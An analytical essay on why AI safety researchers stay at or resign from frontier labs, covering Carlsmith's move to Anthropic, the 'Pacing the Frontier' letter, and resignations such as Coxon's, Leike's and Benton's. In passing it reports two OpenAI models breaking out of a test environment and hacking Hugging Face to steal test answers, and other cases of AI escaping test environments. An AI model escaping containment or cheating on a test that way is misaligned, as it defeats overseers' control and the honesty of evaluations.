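Researchers who say publicly that they fear what their lab is building explain in different ways why they stay. Some describe the conflict at length and set terms for living with it. Others blame a race that no single company can stop, or say only that their work might make a catastrophe less likely. In these statements, researchers are justifying a divided position to an audience and may not be revealing how they feel about their lab, so any label from the four-part model is an inference.

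### Carlsmith's terms for joining Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith published *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* on November 3, 2025, shortly before he started work on Claude's constitution. He showed the post to the communications staff of both organizations first, but wrote that he was speaking only for himself.

Carlsmith estimated a double-digit probability that the technology built by companies like Anthropic would destroy humanity's future. He saw a serious chance that Anthropic would cause this or play an important part in it, and thought everyone who chose to work there should face that. He thought no private company should be able to impose such a risk on every living person. He believed no developer had an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He had worked on the question for much of a year, and the most promising plan he knew of was to get lucky or have AI systems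 solve the problem.

Carlsmith gave two main reasons for joining anyway. The first was that Anthropic probably does more good than harm. A frontier lab can study dangerous behavior in the newest models, share the evidence and support regulation, and he thought Anthropic was unusually likely to do these things. He judged that this outweighed its contribution to the AI race, though he was less sure than he wanted to be. He also distrusted any argument that relied on the company making crippling commercial sacrifices.

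The second part was that one person's work can do good even at a company that does harm overall. Carlsmith gave Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez, two safety researchers already at Anthropic, as examples of people who seemed right to be there. Unlike the first part, this argument would still hold if Anthropic turned out to make the world worse, so someone who accepted it could stay at a lab through almost anything the lab did. Hirschman noticed the same problem with officials who opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in government.

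Before he accepted the job at Anthropic, Carlsmith negotiated what he could say publicly. Anthropic has to approve public writing about his work there. He can publish anything else, including on AI, without approval if he makes clear that he speaks for himself, though he planned to keep the communications staff informed. He still expected informal pressure and lack of time to restrict him somewhat, and said that being unable to write as he wished would be a strong reason to leave. He did not intend to act as Anthropic's defender, but he also did not accept a duty to object every time he disagreed with it.

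Readers of the post pressed him about shares. One argued that a person who helps decide how Claude should behave should not stand to lose a fortune if the right answer is to stop. Carlsmith replied that the conflict of interest was real, but that he would accept the shares for now and keep the decision under review. He wanted to be able to donate money, and he also mentioned his own security, his freedom to change careers and his family. Another Anthropic employee in the discussion thought that shares barely affected their judgment. They worried more about the influence of their social circle, their high-status job and the appeal of being in the know, which are closer to identification than money is.

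The post is vaguer about what would make Carlsmith resign and mentions no event that would decide it. He hoped that if he concluded working at Anthropic was a mistake, he would simply admit it and leave, but he thought he was more likely to leave for more useful work elsewhere. An employee who had joined Anthropic in 2021 was firmer in another online discussion, saying they had written down certain lines and would quit if any were crossed. Written lines are harder to reinterpret later than a general willingness to leave, but if they stay private, only the person who wrote them can check whether they have been crossed.

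Carlsmith was proud to have been part of Open Philanthropy, his old employer, and said he would carry it with him, much like the loyal Penn State alumni, but he described Anthropic, his new employer, as a place where he might be useful. Part of him was excited about the new job, and another part felt heavier because he thought humanity wasn't ready for this kind of work. These mixed feelings concern the task more than the company, so they are weak evidence of ambivalent identification.

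The post records what Carlsmith intended before his first day, and he does not appear to have published an account of how the arrangement has worked out. It still gives readers a baseline. If he began defending Anthropic by reflex, or stopped writing about its risks, they could compare that with what he promised. A change in his opinions would be harder to interpret. He declined to rule out learning things that would bring him closer to his colleagues' views, so a warmer opinion of Anthropic might come from identification or from what he found out there. The research on network marketing suggested that knowing the company's faults in advance would not necessarily prevent an attachment.

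### Two replies to a resignation

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), replied that Coxon was "correct here" and put the chance above 10 percent within a decade. Hubinger added that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best", but that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

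Hubinger agreed with less of what Coxon said than the headlines implied. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* prints Hubinger's reply directly after Coxon's post about what AI developers believe, and the reply echoes that post's wording. Coxon had also accused OpenAI and Anthropic of acting irresponsibly, but Hubinger said that Anthropic is trying its best and so does not seem to share that accusation. The reply combines great fear of the technology with trust in the company's intentions, and it would be a mistake to count it as distrust of Anthropic's leaders.

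Stanciuc thinks Coxon and Hubinger disagreed about a single argument, that a lab that stops will only hand the lead to whoever worries least. In this reading, Coxon no longer found the argument a good enough reason to keep working, and Hubinger did. This is plausible, but it is Stanciuc's inference, since Hubinger's quoted remarks are about the danger and the company's efforts and do not explain the decision to stay.

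Samuel Marks leads Anthropic's research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI systems that may become more capable than their supervisors. Writing in a personal capacity, Marks recommended Coxon's thread and added that a developer's more senior employees tended to be more concerned. Marks said developers keep building AI because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are racing against less responsible rivals. According to Marks, they can nudge AI systems toward better behavior but can't robustly align them, and their plan, as far as they have one, is to make AI systems good enough at alignment to align their own successors.

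Marks ended by hoping that safety research at Anthropic would reduce the chance of extinction. That reason for doing the work would apply equally well at another lab or a nonprofit. Marks neither praised nor criticized Anthropic's leaders. Someone more attached to a field than to an employer, whom Gouldner called a cosmopolitan, might write this way, but so might a loyal employee who thinks praising the company would make the warning less believable.

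Marks comes slightly closer than Hubinger to criticizing the labs' motives by mentioning commercial incentives, but applies the point to AI developers in general. The remark about seniority includes executives among those who are frightened, and neither reply presents worried researchers as opposed to their bosses.

### Staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Employees of the other leading labs have voiced similar fears. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 10 percent or more and called that "ridiculously high". In a post quoted in Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026), Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, wondered for the first time whether things were moving too fast, but wasn't sure.

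Clark wrote that post a few hours before Coxon resigned, so the resignation cannot have prompted it. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports that the resignation did prompt other warnings from people at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. One post in Coxon's thread had 24.1 million views within about two days. Speaking up is easier when colleagues are doing the same and the public is paying attention, so a burst of statements in one week is weak evidence of how many researchers had been worried all along or how many still kept quiet.

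OpenAI and Google staff had already written about the danger in July, in personal comments attached to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from lab employees. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" toward the point at which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, and said that no actor was willing to stop alone. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, worried that safety efforts would fall behind and that international competition would leave very little margin for error. Matthew Rahtz of Google had spent three years measuring what AI systems can do and was still shocked by the recent pace.

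The fear in these comments is about competition between labs and between countries. Stephanie Chan, another Google researcher, even cites DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, among the leaders who have publicly supported being able to slow down.

Competition may well be the correct diagnosis, but it is also a comfortable one for researchers who stay, because it implies that resigning would change little. Outsiders can't tell from the diagnosis alone whether a researcher reached it by studying the industry or because it made the job easier to keep. Nor can they use it to tell a researcher who feels torn about the company from one who is wholly loyal, since chief executives offer the same diagnosis.

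### The Pacing the Frontier letter

The letter appeared on July 28, 2026. It warns that labs may be close to automating AI research, after which progress could outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Governments and companies might then need to slow development, but competition discourages each from doing so alone. The letter asks only that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development, and does not ask any company to slow down.

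The letter's website listed 1,171 signers in late July. The count had passed 1,200 by July 29, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* (Nolan, 2026), and 1,300 by September. OpenAI employees contributed 394 of the signatures, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom the company had fired.

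Many of the signers were senior. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer and a co-founder. OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google's head of AI safety and alignment Anca Dragan, and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta's AI division, also signed.

Nolan connects the letter to an incident that had alarmed people inside and outside the labs. Earlier in July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. Some employees may have signed because of views they already held, and others because of that month's news.

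The signers also seem to have wanted different things. Marks, who signed, wrote in September that many lab employees "desperately want to slow down" and that the letter expressed this. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had talked to many of the signers and told Nolan that they wanted to be able to pause later, not to pause now. Wildeford and Marks may have talked to different people, and someone can want a slower pace without wanting to stop. But two colleagues could evidently sign the same sentence while disagreeing about whether their lab should change course now.

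### What a signature can show about identity

On its own, a signature shows that a named person was willing to be associated with a text on a certain date, but not how strongly they felt or what they were attached to. An Anthropic researcher who signed *Pacing the Frontier* was publicly agreeing with the chief executive, so the signature is not evidence of a split with the company. Executives and engineers who build the models also signed, so a signature does not show that someone belongs to the safety community either.

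The signers from all the labs together were a small minority of the people who could have signed, since Anthropic alone had more than 5,000 employees by November 2026. Some of the rest must have disagreed with the letter, but others may not have seen it or may have thought it too weak, so the size of the list doesn't show how many people agreed. The website also carried 76 personal comments, about one for every fifteen signers. These are better evidence of what people believed, because the commenters had to choose their own words.

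A researcher may support a policy without signing a public statement that calls for it. In 2025 several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. Carlsmith did not sign. When readers asked why, he replied that he supported the right kind of ban but wanted to think more about the requirement of public support.

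An earlier letter from OpenAI's staff looks like much stronger evidence of identification. In November 2023 the company's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed the letter, demanding that the board reinstate him and resign, and threatening to follow him to Microsoft if it refused.

The staff were willing to leave OpenAI for Microsoft if they could keep working with Altman and one another. This suggests that they identified more with their leader or their colleagues than with the nonprofit whose board governed the company. Those who had come to identify with OpenAI through Altman may have remained more attached to him than to the organization.

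Others may have had more practical motives. The crisis endangered a planned sale of employee shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and it is hard to hold out when nine in ten colleagues have signed. Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, signed the letter although, as a board member, he had helped fire Altman. His signature may have been sincere, but it did not predict a lasting attachment to the company, which he left six months later.

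The two letters are hard to compare as measures of loyalty because they asked for different things. In 2023 the staff sided with their leader against the board. In 2026 employees of rival companies asked a government to help all of them, and nobody threatened to leave. A person could sign both without changing their mind. Pachocki, who had resigned in protest when the board fired Altman and then returned, signed *Pacing the Frontier* as OpenAI's chief scientist.

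A signature would reveal more if the employer opposed the statement. The call for a ban on superintelligence came closer to such a statement, because the ban would halt what the labs were trying to build. But a researcher who signed it might still be a loyal member who thinks the company has gone wrong, like the Catholics who wanted to change the church without giving up their faith.

### Whether staying lends a lab undeserved trust

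Outsiders may take a respected safety researcher's presence at a lab as a sign that the lab is safe. Carlsmith raised this objection to his own job at Anthropic. He accepted that some people would read too much into his decision, and said he was writing partly to make clear how much he endorsed. Taking the job did express some approval, since he felt better about Anthropic's attitude to safety than about some competitors'. But he was considerably more worried about misaligned AI than he believed the typical Anthropic employee or leader was, and he thought he might have pushed harder for regulation.

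This answers the objection for people who read the post, but many more will know only that a well-known writer on AI risk went to work for Anthropic. A statement that the Center for AI Safety promoted in November 2026 shows why this matters to critics. According to the Center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), it challenges the gap between the company's "safety" branding and its attempt to build self-improving AI. If that branding relies partly on the safety staff's reputations, then staff who share the critics' worries are helping to sustain an image they may not believe in.

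Frank warnings may not remove the problem, because a company whose employees can say that its product might kill everyone looks unusually honest. Nate Soares, a longtime critic of the race to superintelligence, doubts that the honesty extends to the top. His *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) describes a September interview in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Hubinger had answered almost the same question with an emphatic yes. By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject to whom Coxon had been criticizing, and came closest to an answer when he said that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". Someone who trusts Anthropic because of Hubinger's candor would be relying on a quality that its chief executive did not show in that interview.

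The trust may be partly deserved, though. In October 2026 Amodei replied to criticisms from Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, in a response reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Calvin had criticized Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of computing power and its decision to drop its unilateral commitment to slow or stop if it could not show that the risk was under control. Amodei conceded some mistakes but argued that the company's sacrifices for safety far outweighed them. For example, Anthropic had supported a California AI safety law when doing so was politically dangerous, and had put strong safeguards against biological weapons on its models. Mowshowitz agreed that the sacrifices were substantial, but thought that other considerations had forced the company to act in several cases.

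A researcher who stays at Anthropic lends it undeserved trust only if people come to trust it more than its record warrants, and these writers disagree about the record. A narrower version of the objection is stronger. A staff list doesn't show which of the company's practices a researcher would vouch for, so outsiders are likely to assume the researcher approves of all of them. Among those who stay, only the ones who publish their disagreements help correct this misunderstanding, and they reduce it only a little.

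Employing safety researchers makes the company look better, but it also makes their warnings more credible. Axios wrote that ignoring these researchers would be reckless because they see models that the public has not. Hubinger could not have said "we really do earnestly believe" it with the same authority a year after leaving for a university. However, some critics dismiss the warnings as a way to raise the labs' valuations and attract regulation that favors them. They would presumably listen more to someone who had given up the job and the shares.

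A researcher who is at Anthropic only for the computing power lends it as much credibility as one who identifies with it. Identification may still affect how researchers respond to the objection, since someone who feels the company's reputation as their own has a personal reason to believe that the company deserves the trust.

### Distance from the safety community

Researchers can also have mixed feelings about the safety community. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from that community. Many had also been involved in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. Its members came to see AI as one of the most neglected risks. Before Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, several prominent figures in AI safety openly broke with the company. On the day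 of the sale, more than 100 protesters, including Coxon, gathered outside its headquarters.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community" and that many researchers he knew considered it the company most likely to get everyone killed. The first remark fits the fear of being mistaken for a supporter that Elsbach and Bhattacharya found in their NRA study. Anthropic talks about catastrophic risk in much the same terms as the community, so outsiders could easily confuse the two. Community members who oppose Anthropic therefore have more reason to publicly distance themselves from it than from a lab that never mentions catastrophic risk.

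Distance in the other direction is harder to document. Carlsmith wrote in a footnote that parts of the community had been too purist about safety work that might also speed up AI development. He acknowledged the complaint that Anthropic was absorbing too much of the community's talent, but decided to add to the problem by joining. He still described himself as focused on AI safety, and his criticism reads like a member's. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, went further, telling *Wired* in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term "effective altruism" and thought it somewhat outdated. But she is an executive, not a safety researcher, and rejecting a label falls well short of defining oneself against a movement.

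Anthropic also offers its staff a strong identity. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a *Washington Post* article based on interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the company. Employees call themselves Ants and believe they share a mission to safeguard humanity. Amodei addresses them in essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks. The company has screened recruits with a "culture interview", even for back-office jobs, and one hiring manager joked in a text message that it was a bit like asking whether the candidate was ready for a cult.

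The article's sources may not be typical, because former employees who spoke to a reporter anonymously are more likely than most to be disenchanted. But if the description is roughly right, a safety researcher at Anthropic no longer needs the outside community to belong to a group that takes AI risk seriously. A researcher who came to believe that Anthropic takes the risk more seriously than anyone else might stop checking the company against outside opinions while remaining just as afraid of AI.

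People also leave effective altruism for the opposite reason. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and wants humanists to take the lead instead. A lab researcher might avoid the movement because its members attack their employer, while a campaigner might avoid it because its members work there. Both could truthfully say they are not effective altruists, so the statement is poor evidence of how someone feels about a lab.

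No safety researcher still working at a major lab appears to have publicly renounced the safety community. Most may remain attached to it, or they may be avoiding a public quarrel with friends and possible future employers. Some may have drifted away unnoticed, because people rarely announce that they no longer identify with a group. They might still sign the community's letters and give the same estimates of the risk.

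## Resignations and how leavers become public critics

Someone who resigns from a lab may still define themselves through it, against it, or both. Disidentification requires both separation from the lab and a negative relation to it. Resigning provides much of the separation, but warning the public about AI does not establish a negative relation, because a leaver may be far more worried about the technology than angry at the lab.

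### OpenAI's leavers in 2024

Nolan notes that until September 2026, departing researchers had aimed most of their public rebukes at OpenAI and few at Anthropic. The best-known rebuke came from Jan Leike, who joined OpenAI in 2021 and later led its Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever. The team was looking for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, that his team had struggled to get enough computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quoted that last remark more than two years later.

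Leike ended by telling the staff who remained that he was counting on them, which suggests he did not see them as enemies. Within two weeks he had joined Anthropic to continue the same research, and he was still leading alignment work there in 2025.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 after about two years. He wrote that he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly around the time it built artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. He also refused to sign the company's exit agreement, expecting this to cost him shares worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth. OpenAI soon said that it would not take back vested shares, so he apparently kept them.

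Kokotajlo later founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes forecasts. Its best-known work, *AI 2027* (2025), is a month-by-month scenario in which competing labs lose control of their systems. The writers invented the leading lab, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the signers were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two were a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind. The signers argued that ordinary whistleblower protections cover illegal acts, while many of the risks from AI don't involve breaking the law.

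The signers asked AI companies not to enforce agreements that stop people from criticizing them over risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organization. They also asked companies to support a culture of open criticism and not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. These requests would mostly help people criticize a company while they still work there. Neel Nanda, the signer then working at DeepMind, gave his name and was still there in September 2026. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous.

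Steven Adler worked on safety at OpenAI for about four years and left in November 2024. When he announced his departure in January 2025, he said he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of AI development and called the race toward AGI a very risky gamble. He has since made a second career of writing about the labs. He writes a newsletter, and in an October 2025 opinion article for *The New York Times* he told readers not to trust OpenAI's claims about the safety of erotic chats. In 2026 he was still commenting on the industry and was at least as harsh about Anthropic, where he never worked, as he was about OpenAI.

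In April 2025 Adler, Kokotajlo and ten other former employees asked a court to accept their brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. They argued that the nonprofit's control of the company was essential to OpenAI's mission and should continue. They opposed OpenAI's leaders by appealing to what OpenAI had promised to be, much as the lay Catholics did with their church. So at least some of OpenAI's most persistent critics may still identify with the OpenAI they joined.

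### Anthropic's leavers in 2026

Mrinank Sharma joined Anthropic in 2023, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, and led its safeguards research team. On February 9, 2026, he posted a resignation letter warning that the world was in peril from AI and a series of connected crises. NDTV's *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'* quotes him as saying that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", both in himself and at Anthropic, where he said people faced constant pressure to set aside what mattered most.

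Sharma wrote in his resignation letter that he and others had found it hard to live by their values, but he gave no examples. People online guessed that Anthropic had compromised on safety to release products faster, and NDTV repeated the guess. The letter supports it only weakly, since he listed himself first among those who had struggled. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost*, which made fun of the letter and its footnotes, reported that he planned to become "invisible" and study poetry. He does not appear to have campaigned against Anthropic since.

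Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR, an independent organization that assesses the risks of AI systems. He had meant to write about leaving at some point, and Jacob Coxon's resignation led him to do so that same week, on September 11. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) says that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, and that "this is not about one particular company". He thought it was partly luck that Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the one in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face.

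Benton's choice of employer follows from his argument. He thought that engineers could build the tools for slowing AI progress, but that politicians would not act while nobody outside the companies could see what was happening inside them. A lab could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. He wanted companies to disclose how fast their systems were improving, report incidents and near misses, and let outsiders check their safety plans. He also wrote warmly about former colleagues and described many of them as terrified by what they were building. He vouched that Evan Hubinger, his former manager, was sincere in his estimate of the risk.

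Jacob Coxon, who resigned on September 8, had worked for three years not on safety but on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data and gains most of its general ability. He spent most of that time at OpenAI, and reports differ on how long he was at Anthropic. *I Agree With Jacob*, a blog post about the episode (paddo, 2026), cites a report that he joined in July and critics who put his stay at six weeks. Coxon said four months in *Scoop*, an Axios interview (Mills, 2026). His own figure seems the best to use, since he would know and Anthropic could easily contradict him.

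In the post announcing his resignation, Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". But he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors. He worried that it might in the future, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He also thought that people at Anthropic sometimes feared OpenAI and China too much, and that this fear helped them justify pushing ahead.

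In a TIME interview, reprinted as The Bhutanese's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, Coxon said AI development was speeding up and was not under control, but no single discovery made him leave. He regretted his part in that development, though he thought the danger was easier to see in hindsight. Before resigning, he talked to many colleagues, who largely agreed about the risks but had accepted that the race would go on and that the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible.

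He was more critical of OpenAI than of Anthropic. By his account, people at Anthropic debated the risks openly, while fear of leaks at OpenAI discouraged frank discussion and made it hard to tell what executives really thought. He also said OpenAI had many more people who were there just for the money or had not thought about the stakes. His complaint about Anthropic's staff was that they understood the danger and raced anyway, because they believed no one else would act responsibly.

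### Google DeepMind's leavers, and others

Bilal Chughtai, a research engineer who worked on safety at Google DeepMind, left in July 2026 but did not speak out until September 14, six days after Coxon. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could ‘kill all humans’* (2026), he wrote that he "earnestly" believed AI could kill everyone and that time to prevent this might be running out. Coxon had used the same adverb. The delay suggests that Coxon's post and the attention it got affected when Chughtai spoke and perhaps how he phrased it, but they had nothing to do with his decision to leave.

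Chughtai's statement was also more hopeful than the headlines. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *又一位研究员发布离职警告 谷歌前员工：AI可能害死所有人* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, adds that he was still optimistic that AI could be made safe and that his next job would focus on this. His LinkedIn profile listed BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that trains people in AI safety. He objected to AI's default path, and neither report quotes him accusing Google of anything.

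Josh Engels, who worked on safety at DeepMind, left around the same time. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* that Engels thought advanced AI systems could cause serious harm within five years.

David Robinson, who wanted labs run like nuclear plants, also left OpenAI's safety team in 2026. OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Wang and Balesni, so their open letter differs from a resignation statement, though it may express the same beliefs. Someone who loses a job they wanted to keep may be angrier at the company than someone who resigned, and also more attached to it.

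### Who meets both parts of the definition

The table judges each person by their public words and actions. Nobody has given these people a questionnaire, so the entries are interpretations.

| Leaver | Separation from the company | Negative relation to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Leike | Partial: left, but appealed to OpenAI's staff to do better | Criticized its priorities; joined a rival to do similar research |
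| Kokotajlo | Clear | Partial: distrusted its conduct and opposed its plans in court, but defended its mission |
| Adler | Clear | Partial: disputes its safety claims, but criticizes other labs too |
| Sharma | Partial: included himself in the criticism | None stated |
| Benton | Clear, though warm toward colleagues | Toward the industry more than toward Anthropic |
| Coxon | Clear | Partial: accused both employers of irresponsibility, then praised Anthropic's chief executive, then joined a protest against the company |
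| Chughtai | Clear | None stated |

No one in the table clearly meets both parts of the definition, though Kokotajlo, Adler and Coxon come closest. If disidentification required only separation, as the 2025 symposium proposed, most of the seven would qualify, including people who have said nothing hostile about their former employer.

Bhattacharya and Elsbach's survey included the statement "The NRA's failures are my successes." Former lab employees would find it harder to agree with a version about their lab. People who think a lab could cause a catastrophe have a strong reason to want its safety work to succeed, even if they would be glad to see it fall behind its competitors. They might therefore welcome a commercial setback for the lab but be horrified if its safeguards failed. An opponent of the NRA had no comparable reason to want part of the organization to do well.

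Coxon's attitude toward Anthropic seems to have changed over the autumn. Four days after he resigned, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. In ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026), Coxon called the essay "great" and a substantial step toward what he wanted. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But by November 19, Coxon had joined the protest outside Anthropic's headquarters.

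The agreement in September was narrower than it sounded. As paddo points out, Coxon had written that a solution might require a temporary ban on improving what models can do, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. Coxon had also objected to a private company making such decisions at all. The public evidence fits two explanations for his move from praise to protest. He may have held the same views throughout and protested once it became clear how much of the disagreement remained, or he may have come to see himself as Anthropic's opponent during two months as a famous critic.

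### How a leaver becomes "the former employee"

Coxon had never spoken publicly about his fears before announcing his resignation in his first post on X, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Singularity Paradox*. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, though X counts views rather than people. By the next day, someone had created a Wikipedia article about Coxon.

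Coxon had prepared for some attention. *The Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive quoting him 18 minutes before he posted, and three accounts that cover AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. Skeptics suspected coordination, but paddo describes it as an ordinary press embargo, which anyone leaving with a message might arrange. Coxon told ABC News that he had not been hoping for a big response. This is still believable, because people who brief one newspaper do not usually expect 100 million views.

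Within five days, he gave interviews to Axios, *Wired*, TIME and ABC News. They asked what he had seen at the two companies, what his colleagues believed and whether he regretted his work. Someone who answers such questions several times a day has to keep describing themselves in relation to their old employers, and may begin to think of themselves that way in private. Other people also kept reminding Ebaugh's interviewees of their old roles, but probably few were reminded on national television in the first week after leaving.

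Reporters also simplified who Coxon was. ABC News wrongly called him a former safety researcher. Axios called him a whistleblower in a headline, although Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* notes that he said he was not revealing any secrets about what industry leaders believed. Both errors made him seem more like the leavers readers already knew about. Nearly two weeks after Benton had left Anthropic, Lichtenberg described him as a safety researcher there who had backed Coxon's account. Readers would have taken his support as one more endorsement from inside the company.

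A leaver's fame seems to depend more on timing than on how they feel about the company. paddo compares Coxon's 169 million views by September 13 with about 6 million for Leike's resignation post and about 1 million for Sharma's. Leike and Sharma were both more senior, and both worked on safety. Lichtenberg thinks Coxon drew more attention because much of the public had since turned against the AI industry, largely over data centers. In one poll, 64 percent of respondents said building them rapidly was not a good thing. Lichtenberg also suggests a cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, whether or not it is true. Coxon himself pointed to recent cases of AI systems escaping their test environments. paddo thinks endorsements from senior colleagues mattered most.

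A new job can make the label permanent. Coxon told *Wired* that he might go into independent commentary or work for an auditing or transparency organization, and told TIME that he admired the AI Futures Project. Gizmodo observed that he would have more choices after the post than before it. Such employers can use someone who knows how a frontier lab works. Their audiences and donors also expect them to be independent of the labs, so they pay a leaver partly for no longer belonging to one.

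A leaver's new job could make their criticism last longer. A former OpenAI employee who writes a newsletter about AI companies has to form an opinion of OpenAI's next release, while one who starts a software company can stop talking about OpenAI whenever they like. The job doesn't necessarily create the criticism, though, because people who want to hold labs to account will look for employers that do. Benton had decided to join METR before he published his essay.

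It also becomes harder for critics to change their minds. Suppose a well-known leaver concludes after two years that the lab has become more careful. Saying so would please the lab and disappoint readers, colleagues and perhaps a funder. Some would suspect that the leaver wanted the old job back, and people would quote the earlier warning, which would still be online. Kokotajlo faced a mild version of this when he pushed back his forecast for superhuman AI and news outlets treated the revision as a story in itself. Revising an opinion of a former employer would be more personal than revising a forecast, which forecasters are expected to do.

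Coxon's praise for Amodei shows that a critic can still credit the company. But he gave it within a week of resigning, when agreeing with Amodei supported his own message and he had not yet built a career as a critic. A better test would be whether someone like Adler, after years of criticism, publicly credits OpenAI with an improvement that its other critics dispute.

The evidence is mixed, but it suggests that most leavers do not keep focusing on their old employer when another lab seems more dangerous. Adler has turned his attention to Anthropic. Kokotajlo wrote about an imaginary lab, and Benton about the whole industry. Coxon spent most of his three years at OpenAI and judged its culture more harshly, yet he went to the protest at Anthropic, where he had worked for only four months. He may have gone there only because that was where people were protesting.

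Coxon is also a poor example of love turning to hate, unlike the customers who retaliated against brands they had once defined themselves by. Four months is not long for a company to become part of someone's identity, and he never claimed that Anthropic had. He had a longer history with OpenAI, but he described disliking much about it.

### Rivals, silence and friendly exits

Leike's criticism of OpenAI was as widely quoted as anyone's before Coxon, but he did not become a full-time critic. At Anthropic he could do the research that he said OpenAI had neglected, so he had less need to keep explaining why he left. People could also have dismissed further criticism as marketing, since he now worked for a competitor. For people like Gouldner's cosmopolitans, whose main tie is to their field, a new laboratory replaces most of what the old one provided.

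Sutskever left OpenAI in the same week as Leike. He founded a rival, Safe Superintelligence, which would avoid getting "stuck in a competitive rat race". TIME's *Ilya Sutskever* described the implication that OpenAI was stuck in one as his most critical public remark about the company up to then. It also noted that Safe Superintelligence was at least the third company founded by insiders who believed they could build superintelligence more safely than others, and that the race had only sped up with each one.

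Sutskever had complaints that he did not make public. In 2023 he wrote a long memo to OpenAI's board accusing Altman of a pattern of lying, which came to light two years later in Musk's lawsuit. Anyone judging his attitude from his public statements alone would have thought it close to neutral. Other leavers who said little may also have had private complaints, and a founder has business reasons not to start a quarrel with a larger company.

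Sharma chose a quieter life. His letter got about a million views, and reporters would presumably have kept calling if he had kept answering. His case shows that a dramatic resignation does not have to lead to a career as a critic, although other people still count him as one. In September, both paddo and Lichtenberg listed him among the safety researchers who had left with a warning, and both omitted the ambiguous parts of his letter.

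A leaver can also publicly criticize the technology and stay on good terms with the company. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks. He has put the odds of a catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent, and when he left he said that Google had acted very responsibly. Hinton was in his seventies and already famous, so he didn't need Google's approval or a reputation as its opponent. Chughtai, who was much less established, has so far taken a similar position.

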